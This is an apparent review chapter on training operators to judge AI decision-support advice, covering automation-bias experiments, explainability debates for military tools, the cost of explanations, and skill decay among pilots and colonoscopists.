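Trainees differ in how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how such knowledge relates to reliance on AI advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they next received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

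Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's AI background using two quiz questions, familiarity with AI from the news and other people, and experience with programming and AI applications. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after an AI suggestion. The chance rose to 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

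The experiment cannot establish that a short AI course would do harm by moving beginners up to the peak of the curve. Nobody assigned people to learn about AI, and those who already knew more may have differed in other ways. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since half of the suggestions were right. Participants had little basis for judging the suggestions, as they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than guessing. The top of the scale is also uncertain because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

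In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn about AI and military decision-making. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and the picture showed enough to reveal the error, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following the suggestion, compared with 18% for the others. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

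The cadets rejected correct suggestions about as often as the others did. If their education explains the result, it reduced commission errors but did not change how readily they accepted good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove education was the cause. West Point selects its students, the cadets took part three years after the others, and they were much better at the task itself, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for only some of these differences.

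Both experiments also bear on the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because some of the suggestions supposedly came from a person. The cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI (6.5%) and the human analyst (6.1%), but nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. In the nine-country sample, people were most willing to change their answer for a well-tested human analyst. In this task, then, people did not give advice extra weight just because it came from a computer. These rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show whether wrong advice from the AI and the human analyst did equal harm.

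### General literacy, specific instruction and practice

Preparing people for AI advice can take a few minutes or many hours. A one-sentence warning takes almost no time or effort, but the doctors in Qazi's trial of wrong advice took a 20-hour course. Example-based lessons require someone to test both the tool and its users beforehand.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a warning with no warning, which the Berlin experiments had not done. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard after reading general information about the system, a warning that it could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Those who read the warning checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but the reminder had no such effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this correlation does not establish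 that the warning improved choices. A warning takes only a few seconds to give and seems worth including, even if it is not enough on its own.

Support for broader AI literacy rests more on argument than on trials. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people how AI systems work and what their limits are, and correcting common misconceptions, such as the belief that an LLM's explanation reliably reflects how it reached its answer. It also recommends translating benchmark scores into plain terms, because most people cannot tell what 85% on a technical test means for their own use. The proposals are reasonable, but the paper does not test them.

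Knowing the task well may protect people more than knowing about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience evidently helps, but even the very experienced group lost 37 percentage points. The first ten suggestions resemble a training course that shows only the tool's successes.

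Mozannar and colleagues came closest to comparing types of preparation. Their traffic-light study compared a description of the tool, the same description with practice, and practice with stated lessons. None of these trials gave one group a general AI course and another the same number of hours on the particular tool, and then tested both on right and wrong advice. Many courses combine general and tool-specific training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for example, medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a chatbot in a practice exercise, so it is hard to attribute any benefit to either part.

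A fair comparison would also have to continue after the tool changed. Lessons about one model's weak points will probably work better at first, because people learn exactly what to doubt. But a general habit of checking answers against other evidence may still be useful when a new version makes different mistakes.

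## How much explanation trained operators need during use

Training should give operators a global explanation of their tool, covering how it works and where it tends to fail. Designers can also add a local explanation to each output, such as a list of the radar readings that made a track turn red. Operators who could have predicted the list lose a few seconds reading it, but those who understand the tool in general and cannot tell why it flagged a particular track may need the list to decide whether to fire.

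### Wood's argument for prediction over explanation

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to predict what a system will do, and that they can often do so without an explanation of each decision. Wood, a philosopher, writes mostly about autonomous weapons, but extends the argument to systems in which a person approves each engagement or can stop it. On this view, soldiers know enough to use a system responsibly if they know when it works and when it doesn't, and act accordingly. Explanations might help them learn its limits faster, but they don't need to understand it as well as the people who built it.

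Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who build these systems. If engineers can see what led a system to a decision, they can improve its training and find the cause of unexpected behaviour more quickly. They do this work before and after combat, when they have time to study a long explanation.

An explanation can mislead a soldier during combat. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program classified a photograph of a dog. One heat map showed which parts of the photograph the program treated as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another showed which parts it treated as evidence for a flute. The two maps were almost the same. Someone who saw only the first might have concluded that the "husky" label was well founded, but the map showed only which parts of the photograph the program had used as evidence. A soldier who has often seen a system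 perform well may mistake such an explanation for a justification and not notice the explanation's flaws.

Designers could add detail to explanations, such as the weight the system gave each factor. But soldiers have little time to read in battle, and they might need to train as computer scientists to understand the added detail. Wood also worries that commanders might think anyone with general training could operate a system that explains itself, or that a crew could switch to it from a similar system without much practice. Short explanations leave out many of the factors behind a decision, and Wood expects only people who know the particular system well to recognise which explanations to doubt.

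Wood proposes giving each system, or small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who trains with it, as a soldier trains with a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but can usually predict what it will do. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do but predict this dog less well than its handler does. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, one of which means it has found food and needs to go on the lead in case the food is poisonous. He could tell a stranger that the dog sniffs faster when food is near, but the stranger wouldn't know how fast it normally sniffs.

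### The case for a reason beside an output

Wood's comparison with dogs is an untested argument, and it also gives some support to local explanations. He predicts what his dog will do by watching how it sniffs at that moment, which is information about a single case. An operator who sees only a red symbol has nothing similar to watch. If the display also showed that the track had not answered a friend-or-foe query, or that it differed from most tracks in the tool's training data, an experienced operator could interpret those signs much as Wood interprets the sniffing. A novice would get less from them. The comparison therefore gives good reason not to replace training with explanations, but less reason to withhold explanations from trained operators.

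Dog owners also see every day whether their predictions were right. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, point out that armed forces don't fight routinely, so they gain relevant experience slowly. They also take longer than financial traders to learn whether an automated decision was right, because the effects of a military decision appear later and other events can obscure them. Simulated exercises provide some of the missing experience, but only approximate real operations. A missile crew may therefore never become as familiar with its tool as an owner is with a dog.

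Balis and O'Neill nevertheless share some of Wood's doubts. They call demands for a high level of explainability "not a permanent solution", because these demands currently keep armed forces from using more powerful kinds of AI. They describe another way to build trust. When the French Army introduced machines for packing parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army restored their confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. This was good evidence that the machine worked in general, but it couldn't help a soldier decide whether a particular parachute was faulty.

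Operators of decision-support tools face that second kind of question with every output, and training can only partly prepare them for it. In the earlier invented example, only about 15% of an air-defence tool's alarms were true when the radar picture was cluttered. A crew that has learned this figure still has to decide which alarms to believe. Suppose the display showed whether each alarm rested on one radar return or several. If, in 100 alarms, 14 of the 15 true ones and 17 of the 85 false ones rested on several returns, an alarm with several returns would have a 45% chance of being true (14 out of 31), and an alarm with a single return would have a chance of about 1% (1 out of 69). Trainees could learn what a single return means, but the display would still have to show them which alarms had one.

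Explanations might also stop operators from rejecting good advice that looks strange. In JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), a researcher named Druce recalls a move by a Google DeepMind program in the board game Go that no expert understood but that proved critical to its victory. Druce thinks a military tool could recommend an equally unfamiliar and effective tactic, and that operators would struggle to trust it without knowing the reasoning. This concern is reasonable, but a persuasive explanation could also lead operators to accept a strange tactic that is wrong, so the explanation would need to help them tell good tactics from bad ones.

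Wood's main example of a disaster that explanations would not have prevented is from 1988, when the crew of the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system was not opaque in principle, and Wood blames failures of cooperation between people and between people and equipment. But a "poor human–machine interface" was also to blame, according to the account he cites. A crew can understand a system and still lack a clear view of the facts about one aircraft.

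### What the Red Cross and the Pentagon ask for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers it necessary but not sufficient that users can predict what an autonomous weapon will do. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how the weapons function and what effects they have. The ICRC argues that users who cannot do this cannot control the weapon's effects, which makes the weapon indiscriminate.

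The ICRC does not propose the same ban for decision-support tools. Its later position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), leaves such tools out and refers readers to the submission. In the submission, the ICRC recommends that developers make tools as transparent and explainable as possible, so that users can understand how the inputs led to an output and challenge it. Users should also be able to see how much weight the tool gives to its underlying data and how current those data are. But the interface should not give them so much information that they can no longer engage with it. Wood worries about this same balance, and the ICRC does not specify how much information is too much. The ICRC also wants every user to train on the particular system and then continue with regular exercises, so it does not treat explanations as a replacement for training.

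The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) separates what operators need from what others need. It requires technologies and data sources in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "explainable by relevant personnel", who could be engineers or testers. For operators, it requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", gives feedback on the system's status, and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive doesn't require a reason beside each output, which puts it closer to Wood's position than the word "explainable" suggests.

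Scharre (2023) notes that the previous version of the directive had no explainability requirement, and connects the addition to the rise of deep learning. The wording may change again. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The 2023 version covers weapon systems, so a program that only recommends a course of action to a commander could fall outside it.

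The requirement to show the system's status could matter more than any explanation of its reasoning. On the Gettysburg, a note that a track had no friendly marking would have been accurate, but it would not have alerted the crew that the equipment supplying the markings was faulty. A tool's explanation usually draws on the same inputs as its output, so a bad input can affect both without any sign of trouble. The ICRC tells users to check outputs against all other reasonably available sources, and they still need to do this when the explanation is good.

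### Whether the displayed reason is the real one

Explaining a tool that follows written rules can be as simple as displaying the rule it applied. With a learned model, another program often has to work out which inputs mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several methods for text. One method deletes or masks each word in turn, measures how much the model's output changes, and highlights the words that made the most difference.

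Highlighting single words can miss how they work together. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim against evidence, and the key feature is that the same name appears in both. Highlighting the name does not show that the model matched the two occurrences. An air-defence display could mislead in the same way if it listed an aircraft's speed and height separately when the tool's output depended on the combination.

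Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to the user, a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output, and a useful one helps the user do the task. A language model can write a fluent paragraph that is plausible but not faithful, which may give users unwarranted confidence in the output. Operators cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Somebody has to test faithfulness beforehand, and an instructor could then tell trainees how far to rely on the explanations, just as they learn how far to rely on the tool.

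### Guidance that helps beginners and hinders experts

Research on teaching also supports reducing explanations as operators gain experience. Guidance that helps novices becomes useless or even harmful to people who know more, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller found this in the 1990s with trainees in the electrical trades. Beginners learned more from wiring diagrams with written explanations than from diagrams alone, but after further training they did better with the diagrams alone.

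The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner looking at a wiring diagram sees many separate parts, and the text connects them. An experienced electrician recognises the whole circuit. Text beside the diagram is hard to ignore, so the electrician spends effort reading it and comparing it with what they already know.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues combined 60 experiments with nearly 6,000 learners. People who knew little about a subject learned more with more assistance, by about half a standard deviation, while those who knew a lot learned more with less assistance, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. This effect of prior knowledge therefore seems real and fairly large, at least in education.

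The effect is less certain to apply to decision aids, because these experiments mostly measured what people had learned, whereas an operator needs to decide correctly while the explanation is on the screen. Lessons also explain things that stay the same, such as how a circuit works, but a local explanation may contain a fact that even the most experienced operator could not have known, for instance that an alarm is based on one radar return. The effect is more likely to apply when the display repeats general knowledge, such as a reminder beside every track that aircraft with faulty transponders cannot answer a friend-or-foe query.

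Researchers could test this with a decision aid by training half of a group on the tool, then giving explanations during use to half of the trained people and half of the untrained people. The study of AI lessons by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had similar groups, although the help during use was advice on whether to rely on the AI rather than a reason for its answer. In the traffic-light spotting task, the advice raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points among people who had read only a description of the tool and lowered it by 2.7 points among those who had taken the full lessons. This looks like expertise reversal, although with about 50 people in each group, chance could explain much of the difference. The exam questions showed the opposite pattern, with the advice lowering accuracy by 5.2 points among people without lessons and by only 0.7 points among those with them. The study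 gives no clear sign that trained people gained from repeated guidance, but it can't establish that repetition harms them.

### Who opens explanations, and when

In 1999, Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat reviewed research on explanations in knowledge-based systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human experts. They concluded that people look at explanations mainly when something in the output surprises them, when they want to learn, or when they lack information they need for the task. They also expected people to use explanations more when getting them takes little effort. In 2000, Ji-Ye Mao and Benbasat studied how people use such explanations by having them think aloud as they worked. They also considered ease of access important, and linked explanations to the relevant text so that users did not have to search for them.

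Novices and experts may also want different explanations. Vicky Arnold and colleagues (2006) gave insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 more junior staff, a working knowledge-based system to help with a complex judgement. The junior staff made more use of general explanations of how pieces of information were related, which were available while they entered information. The senior staff made more use of explanations of the system's conclusion. This fits the idea that operators need general explanations when they start and can later manage with reasons for particular outputs.

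Arnold and colleagues also found that people followed the system's recommendations more often when explanations were available. This is an improvement only if the additional recommendations they followed were right. The participants were experts in insolvency but not in the tool, so the result cannot show what a senior professional would want to read after a year of daily use.

Operators tend to open explanations when an output surprises them, so nothing prompts them to ask about a wrong output that looks normal. Explanations on request would probably have done little for the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed. Others opened the readings without taking them in, so operators may also fail to absorb an explanation that is already on the screen.

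### What explanations do to decisions

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people and the AI advising them were about equally accurate. The AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was correct.

In five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze without help. People have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much effort as solving the original problem. By this reasoning, the explanation "high speed, low altitude, no friendly reply" will help a missile officer only if the officer can quickly compare those facts with something else, such as a flight plan.

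Designers can't assume that if a short explanation helps operators, a more detailed one will help them more. Julia Wright and colleagues (2016) had people supervise a convoy with help from a software agent that suggested route changes. Some information about the agent's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding further information that they found ambiguous made them more complacent again.

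The results are mixed. In the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, various interventions had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used a sequential procedure, in which people typically give their own answer before they see the AI's, but real operators often see the tool's answer first. Someone who has already committed to an answer can compare the explanation with it, so these studies could overestimate how well explanations help people catch mistakes in live work.

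*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on ways of getting information, rather than on explanations of AI advice. The researchers assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to use either a chatbot or a dashboard for three increasingly complex tasks. People using the chatbot reported a lower mental workload and finished the less demanding tasks sooner, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither group was consistently more accurate. For explanations on request, this suggests that asking questions may work well when operators want one fact, but that showing all the facts on the screen may be better when they have to compare many.

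### Counting what explanations cost and save

A hypothetical example shows how to compare the benefits and drawbacks of explanations. Suppose a tool gives 100 outputs, of which 5 are wrong, and a trained operator without explanations would accept them all. With explanations, the operator catches 2 of the 5 errors but also wrongly rejects 1 correct output. Each explanation takes 6 seconds to read. If the tool explains every output, the operator spends 10 minutes reading explanations and makes 4 mistakes instead of 5.

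Whether the explanations are worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the explanations prevent 20 units of harm and cause 1. If rejecting a correct output is ten times as harmful, because it lets a real missile through, the explanations prevent 2 units and cause 10.

The value of explanations also depends on what operators have already learned. If training alone had enabled the operator to catch one of the two errors, the explanations would help catch only the other. They would still cause one wrong rejection, so the operator would spend 10 minutes reading them and make just as many mistakes as without them. A trial with untrained people can therefore make explanations look more valuable than they would be to trained operators.

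Routine explanations are also harder to justify when the tool is more reliable. Suppose the explanations still reveal 40% of errors and cause the operator to reject 1 in 95 correct outputs, but the tool is wrong only 5 times in 1,000. Over 1,000 outputs, the explanations would reveal 2 errors, cause about 10 wrong rejections, and take 100 minutes to read. If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, explaining every output reduces the total harm from these mistakes only when the tool is wrong more than about 2.6% of the time.

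Showing fewer explanations saves time, but the effect on mistakes depends on which outputs are explained. In the table, the tool is again wrong 5 times in 100, and each explanation of a correct output is assumed to have the same 1-in-95 chance of leading the operator to reject that output.

| When the operator reads an explanation | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Net mistakes avoided | Reading time |
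|---|---|---|---|---|
| For all 100 outputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| On request, for 20 outputs chosen at random | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 minutes |
| On request, for 20 outputs that include both detectable errors | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 minutes |
| For 10 unusual outputs that include one detectable error | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 minute |
| For 10 unusual outputs that are all correct | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 minute |

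Choosing which explanations to read at random is no more efficient than reading them all, since both take 10 minutes for each mistake avoided. An operator who suspects the right outputs gets a better result than one who reads every explanation, and in a fifth of the time. This is another reason to teach failure conditions in training, because operators who know them will have a better idea of when to ask for an explanation.

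Showing explanations only for unusual outputs works nearly as well if the errors are among those outputs, but doesn't help if they aren't. The table may also overstate the benefit of this approach, because people could be quicker to reject a correct output when the tool has marked it as unusual. If the operator rejected one of the nine correct outputs in that group, the benefit would disappear.

A six-second delay also matters more in some jobs than in others. A doctor who sees an alert every ten minutes will hardly notice it, but a pilot should start responding to a collision warning's command within five seconds. Designers avoid the delay by leaving reasons out of these warnings.

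### Choosing when to explain

Explaining every output is the only one of these approaches that doesn't depend on a person or program suspecting an error in advance. It suits new operators, who are still learning how the tool behaves, and tools that are often wrong. With a reliable tool, an operator may stop reading the explanations long before one would have helped. A compact sign, such as a mark for "single radar return", would take less time to read than a sentence, but operators would have to learn what it meant first.

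Explanations on request suit experienced operators better, provided that they have time to ask and some reason to be suspicious. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested a stricter version, in which people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they asked, as one of three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, the three designs as a group reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and explanation automatically, but people liked them less. The participants were not trained operators, and hiding the suggestion probably had an effect of its own. Hiding it would also be impractical for a missile crew, who need to see warnings without asking.

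A tool that explains only unusual outputs needs a way to detect them, such as checking for inputs unlike its training data, disagreement between sensors, or low confidence in its answer. The traffic-light ratings that Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave doctors in 2026 similarly directed attention to particular recommendations, but every recommendation had a rating, so the trial did not test what happens when most outputs carry no warning. Operators might learn to treat the absence of an explanation as a sign that the output is correct, and errors made with high confidence would then be even harder to catch.

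An explanation after the event takes no time away from the decision. The ICRC recommends reviews that examine how reliable the tool's outputs were and how its users responded to them. In such a review, a crew could study a long explanation with an engineer, compare it with what happened, and learn when to doubt similar outputs. Wood's objections about speed and overload don't apply here. But crews need to find out what happened, which in war may take a long time. They should also review correct decisions, because if they look only at the tool's mistakes, they may come to reject too much of its advice.

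A software update can make experienced operators partly novices again. The ICRC wants developers to re-test a tool after any change that alters its function or effects, and to tell users about the limits of the testing. Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval may need it again if its algorithms change substantially. Neither measure by itself corrects operators' outdated beliefs about the tool. One solution would be to give them a short lesson on what has changed and then explain every affected output for a while.

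Operators cannot be expected to discover on their own how an update has changed a tool's outputs. If an update introduced an error that affected 1 in 100 outputs, an operator would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and might not recognise it then. Developers can run thousands of old cases through both versions of the tool and show operators the ones where the answers differ.

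The experiments by Arnold, Buçinca and Mozannar and their colleagues, and the trial by Qazi and Ali's group, were all short. They don't show what happens after weeks or months, when a trained operator has read hundreds of explanations, nearly all of them for correct outputs. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning qualified crews to different explanation schedules for several months of simulator sessions, with occasional planted errors and an update partway through. They would need to count wrong outputs accepted and correct outputs rejected, measure the time spent, and record whether operators were still reading the explanations at the end.

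## How fast skills fade and what refresher training restores

After training, operators can lose their knowledge of how the tool works, their skill in using it, and their skill in doing the task without it. Daily work provides very different amounts of practice in each. An air-defence officer who uses a classification tool on every shift constantly reads its display, but may go months without overriding it or changing its mode. The officer seldom has to recall why a faulty transponder makes a friendly aircraft look suspicious, and may never classify a track unaided. Bainbridge mainly predicted the loss of skill in this unaided work. Military reservists may train only once or twice a year, so they can lose all three at once.

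### What experiments on forgetting have measured

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from just over 50 articles. In most of the experiments, researchers trained a group, tested it, and tested it again after a period without practice. Arthur and colleagues expressed each loss as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). An effect size of −1 means the average fell by one standard deviation.

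| Time without practice | Number of results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

These figures do not form a forgetting curve. The smaller loss at 29 to 90 days must come partly from differences between the tasks and people in each row, because people don't forget a skill in the second week and recover it by the third month. The table shows that large losses can occur within a week. It provides much less evidence about the gaps that matter most to employers, because only 21 of the 178 results come from gaps of more than 90 days. Laboratory studies also supplied 88% of the results.

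Arthur and colleagues put the loss after more than a year at an effect size of about −1.4, which means that the average person scored lower than about 92% of people had scored at the end of training. Their paper incorrectly describes this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. The drop in correct answers depends on the spread of scores. Suppose trainees finish a course with an average of 95% correct. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations lowers the average to 88%. If it is 15 points, the average falls to 74%, which would fail a standard of 80%.

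People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical tasks (average effect sizes of −1.15 and −0.75). Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviations and speed by only 0.32. This is discouraging for operators of decision-support tools, whose main job is to judge advice accurately. People also lost far more when the conditions of the later test differed from those of training (−2.07) than when they were similar (−0.94). Only four results involved different conditions, but they give trainers some reason to hold refreshers on equipment similar to what operators use on duty.

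The evidence is less clear on whether fixed procedures fade faster than other skills. Earlier reviews had concluded that people forget a sequence of separate steps sooner than a continuous activity such as steering. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, with effect sizes of −0.71 for fixed sequences and −1.04 for continuous or open-ended tasks. They suspected this was because the continuous and open-ended group contained many more cognitive tasks.

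Later reviews did not find a simple curve either. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 effects from workplace-relevant training and found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, mostly with short gaps. It covers procedural skills that involve movement, so it is more relevant to flying by hand than to deciding whether a classification is right.

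### Eight months away from a simulator

Few experiments have compared different kinds of training after a long gap. Sauer and colleagues did so in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (2000), using the simulated spacecraft cabin. They trained 13 people to follow procedures and 12 to reason from knowledge of the system, for about six hours each. Eight months after the first test, 17 of the 25 returned, warmed up for three minutes, and then ran the cabin for an hour.

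Overall, participants controlled the cabin better than in the first test, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. Oxygen, pressure and the other conditions were outside their safe ranges 3.0% of the time, down from 5.2%. The improvement came from the hardest faults, in which a control panel had failed and participants had to find an indirect solution. On the faults they had practised in training, the time outside the safe ranges rose from 0.4% to 0.9%.

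The kind of training affected how quickly people identified faults. The procedure group's average time rose from 92 to 131 seconds, while the system group's hardly changed, from 109 to 113 seconds. The procedure group's diagnoses remained about as accurate. Everyone had a written fault-finding guide, and Sauer and colleagues suggest that the procedure group may have used the extra time to consult it. A delay of 39 seconds may not matter in a slow industrial process, but it would use up most of the time for a decision that must be made within a minute.

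Knowledge of the system improved instead of fading. On a six-point scale, the system group's average score rose from 2.6 to 3.3 and the procedure group's from 0.7 to 1.8. The first test may have contributed. After it, the researchers questioned everyone about the control-panel failures, which may have led people to think about possible solutions and made them more confident that solutions existed. The test also continued for two hours beyond the hour used in the comparison, which gave people more practice. Sauer and colleagues considered the extra practice a less likely explanation because performance did not improve during those two hours.

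The experiment had only 17 participants, too few to establish that complex skills last eight months without practice. The researchers estimated the statistical power of their analyses at 12% to 52%, so they could easily have missed real forgetting. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who understand a system will soon need the whole explanation again.

### Airline pilots without their automation

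Pilots who use automation still fly, so they lose practice in only some parts of the job. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. They had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same division among 16 working airline pilots. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. Only two said that they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows pilots which control movements to make.)

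In a Boeing 747 simulator, the pilots' hand control was mostly intact. While descending towards the airport without either aid, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy phase of abandoning a landing and climbing away, when they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

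The pilots had much more difficulty when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer. Almost all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but several lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven of the 16 misidentified where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a significant error. All 16 had practised this kind of navigation extensively early in their careers, but none still practised it even occasionally.

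The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced faults. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All 16 also noticed when the airspeed readings became unreliable, yet 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Nearly all of these pilots would have passed a training exercise that tested only whether operators notice a fault.

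Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. Some may never have been very good at diagnosing failed instruments. The contrast between hand control and thinking is more convincing, because the same pilots did well at the first and badly at the second. It is also consistent with the 1971 experiment and with the larger losses that Arthur and colleagues found for cognitive tasks.

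Paying attention to the automation may help pilots keep these skills. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep practising navigation mentally. But easily distracted pilots might have made more errors in the test simply because they were distracted during it. To check, researchers could ask half of a group of pilots to predict the computer's next step throughout their normal flights, then test everyone without the computer some months later.

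### Doctors after three months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well doctors found adenomas with the AI tool switched off, before and after they had begun using it.

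Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain that difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

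Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but the group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. However, they could not adjust for everything, and they did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

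Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the patients probably remained. The study also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Zhou adds that the result may not apply to American doctors because the overall detection rate of 25.7% was below the US target of 35%.

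The study also had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so detection might have fallen over the same months even without the tool. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that the decrease was larger in centres with higher rates at the start, and saw this as evidence that even skilled doctors can be affected. But a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next, whether or not it introduces AI.

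Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been just as capable of finding adenomas but searched less carefully. Nearly half of the examinations analysed after its introduction (648 of 1,382) took place without AI, so they had plenty of unaided practice. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over an average of almost 28 years. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over colonoscopy videos when a detection tool was on, and this habit could persist when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by Scientific American, that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. If so, more unaided practice might do little by itself, and doctors might benefit more from seeing how many adenomas they miss.

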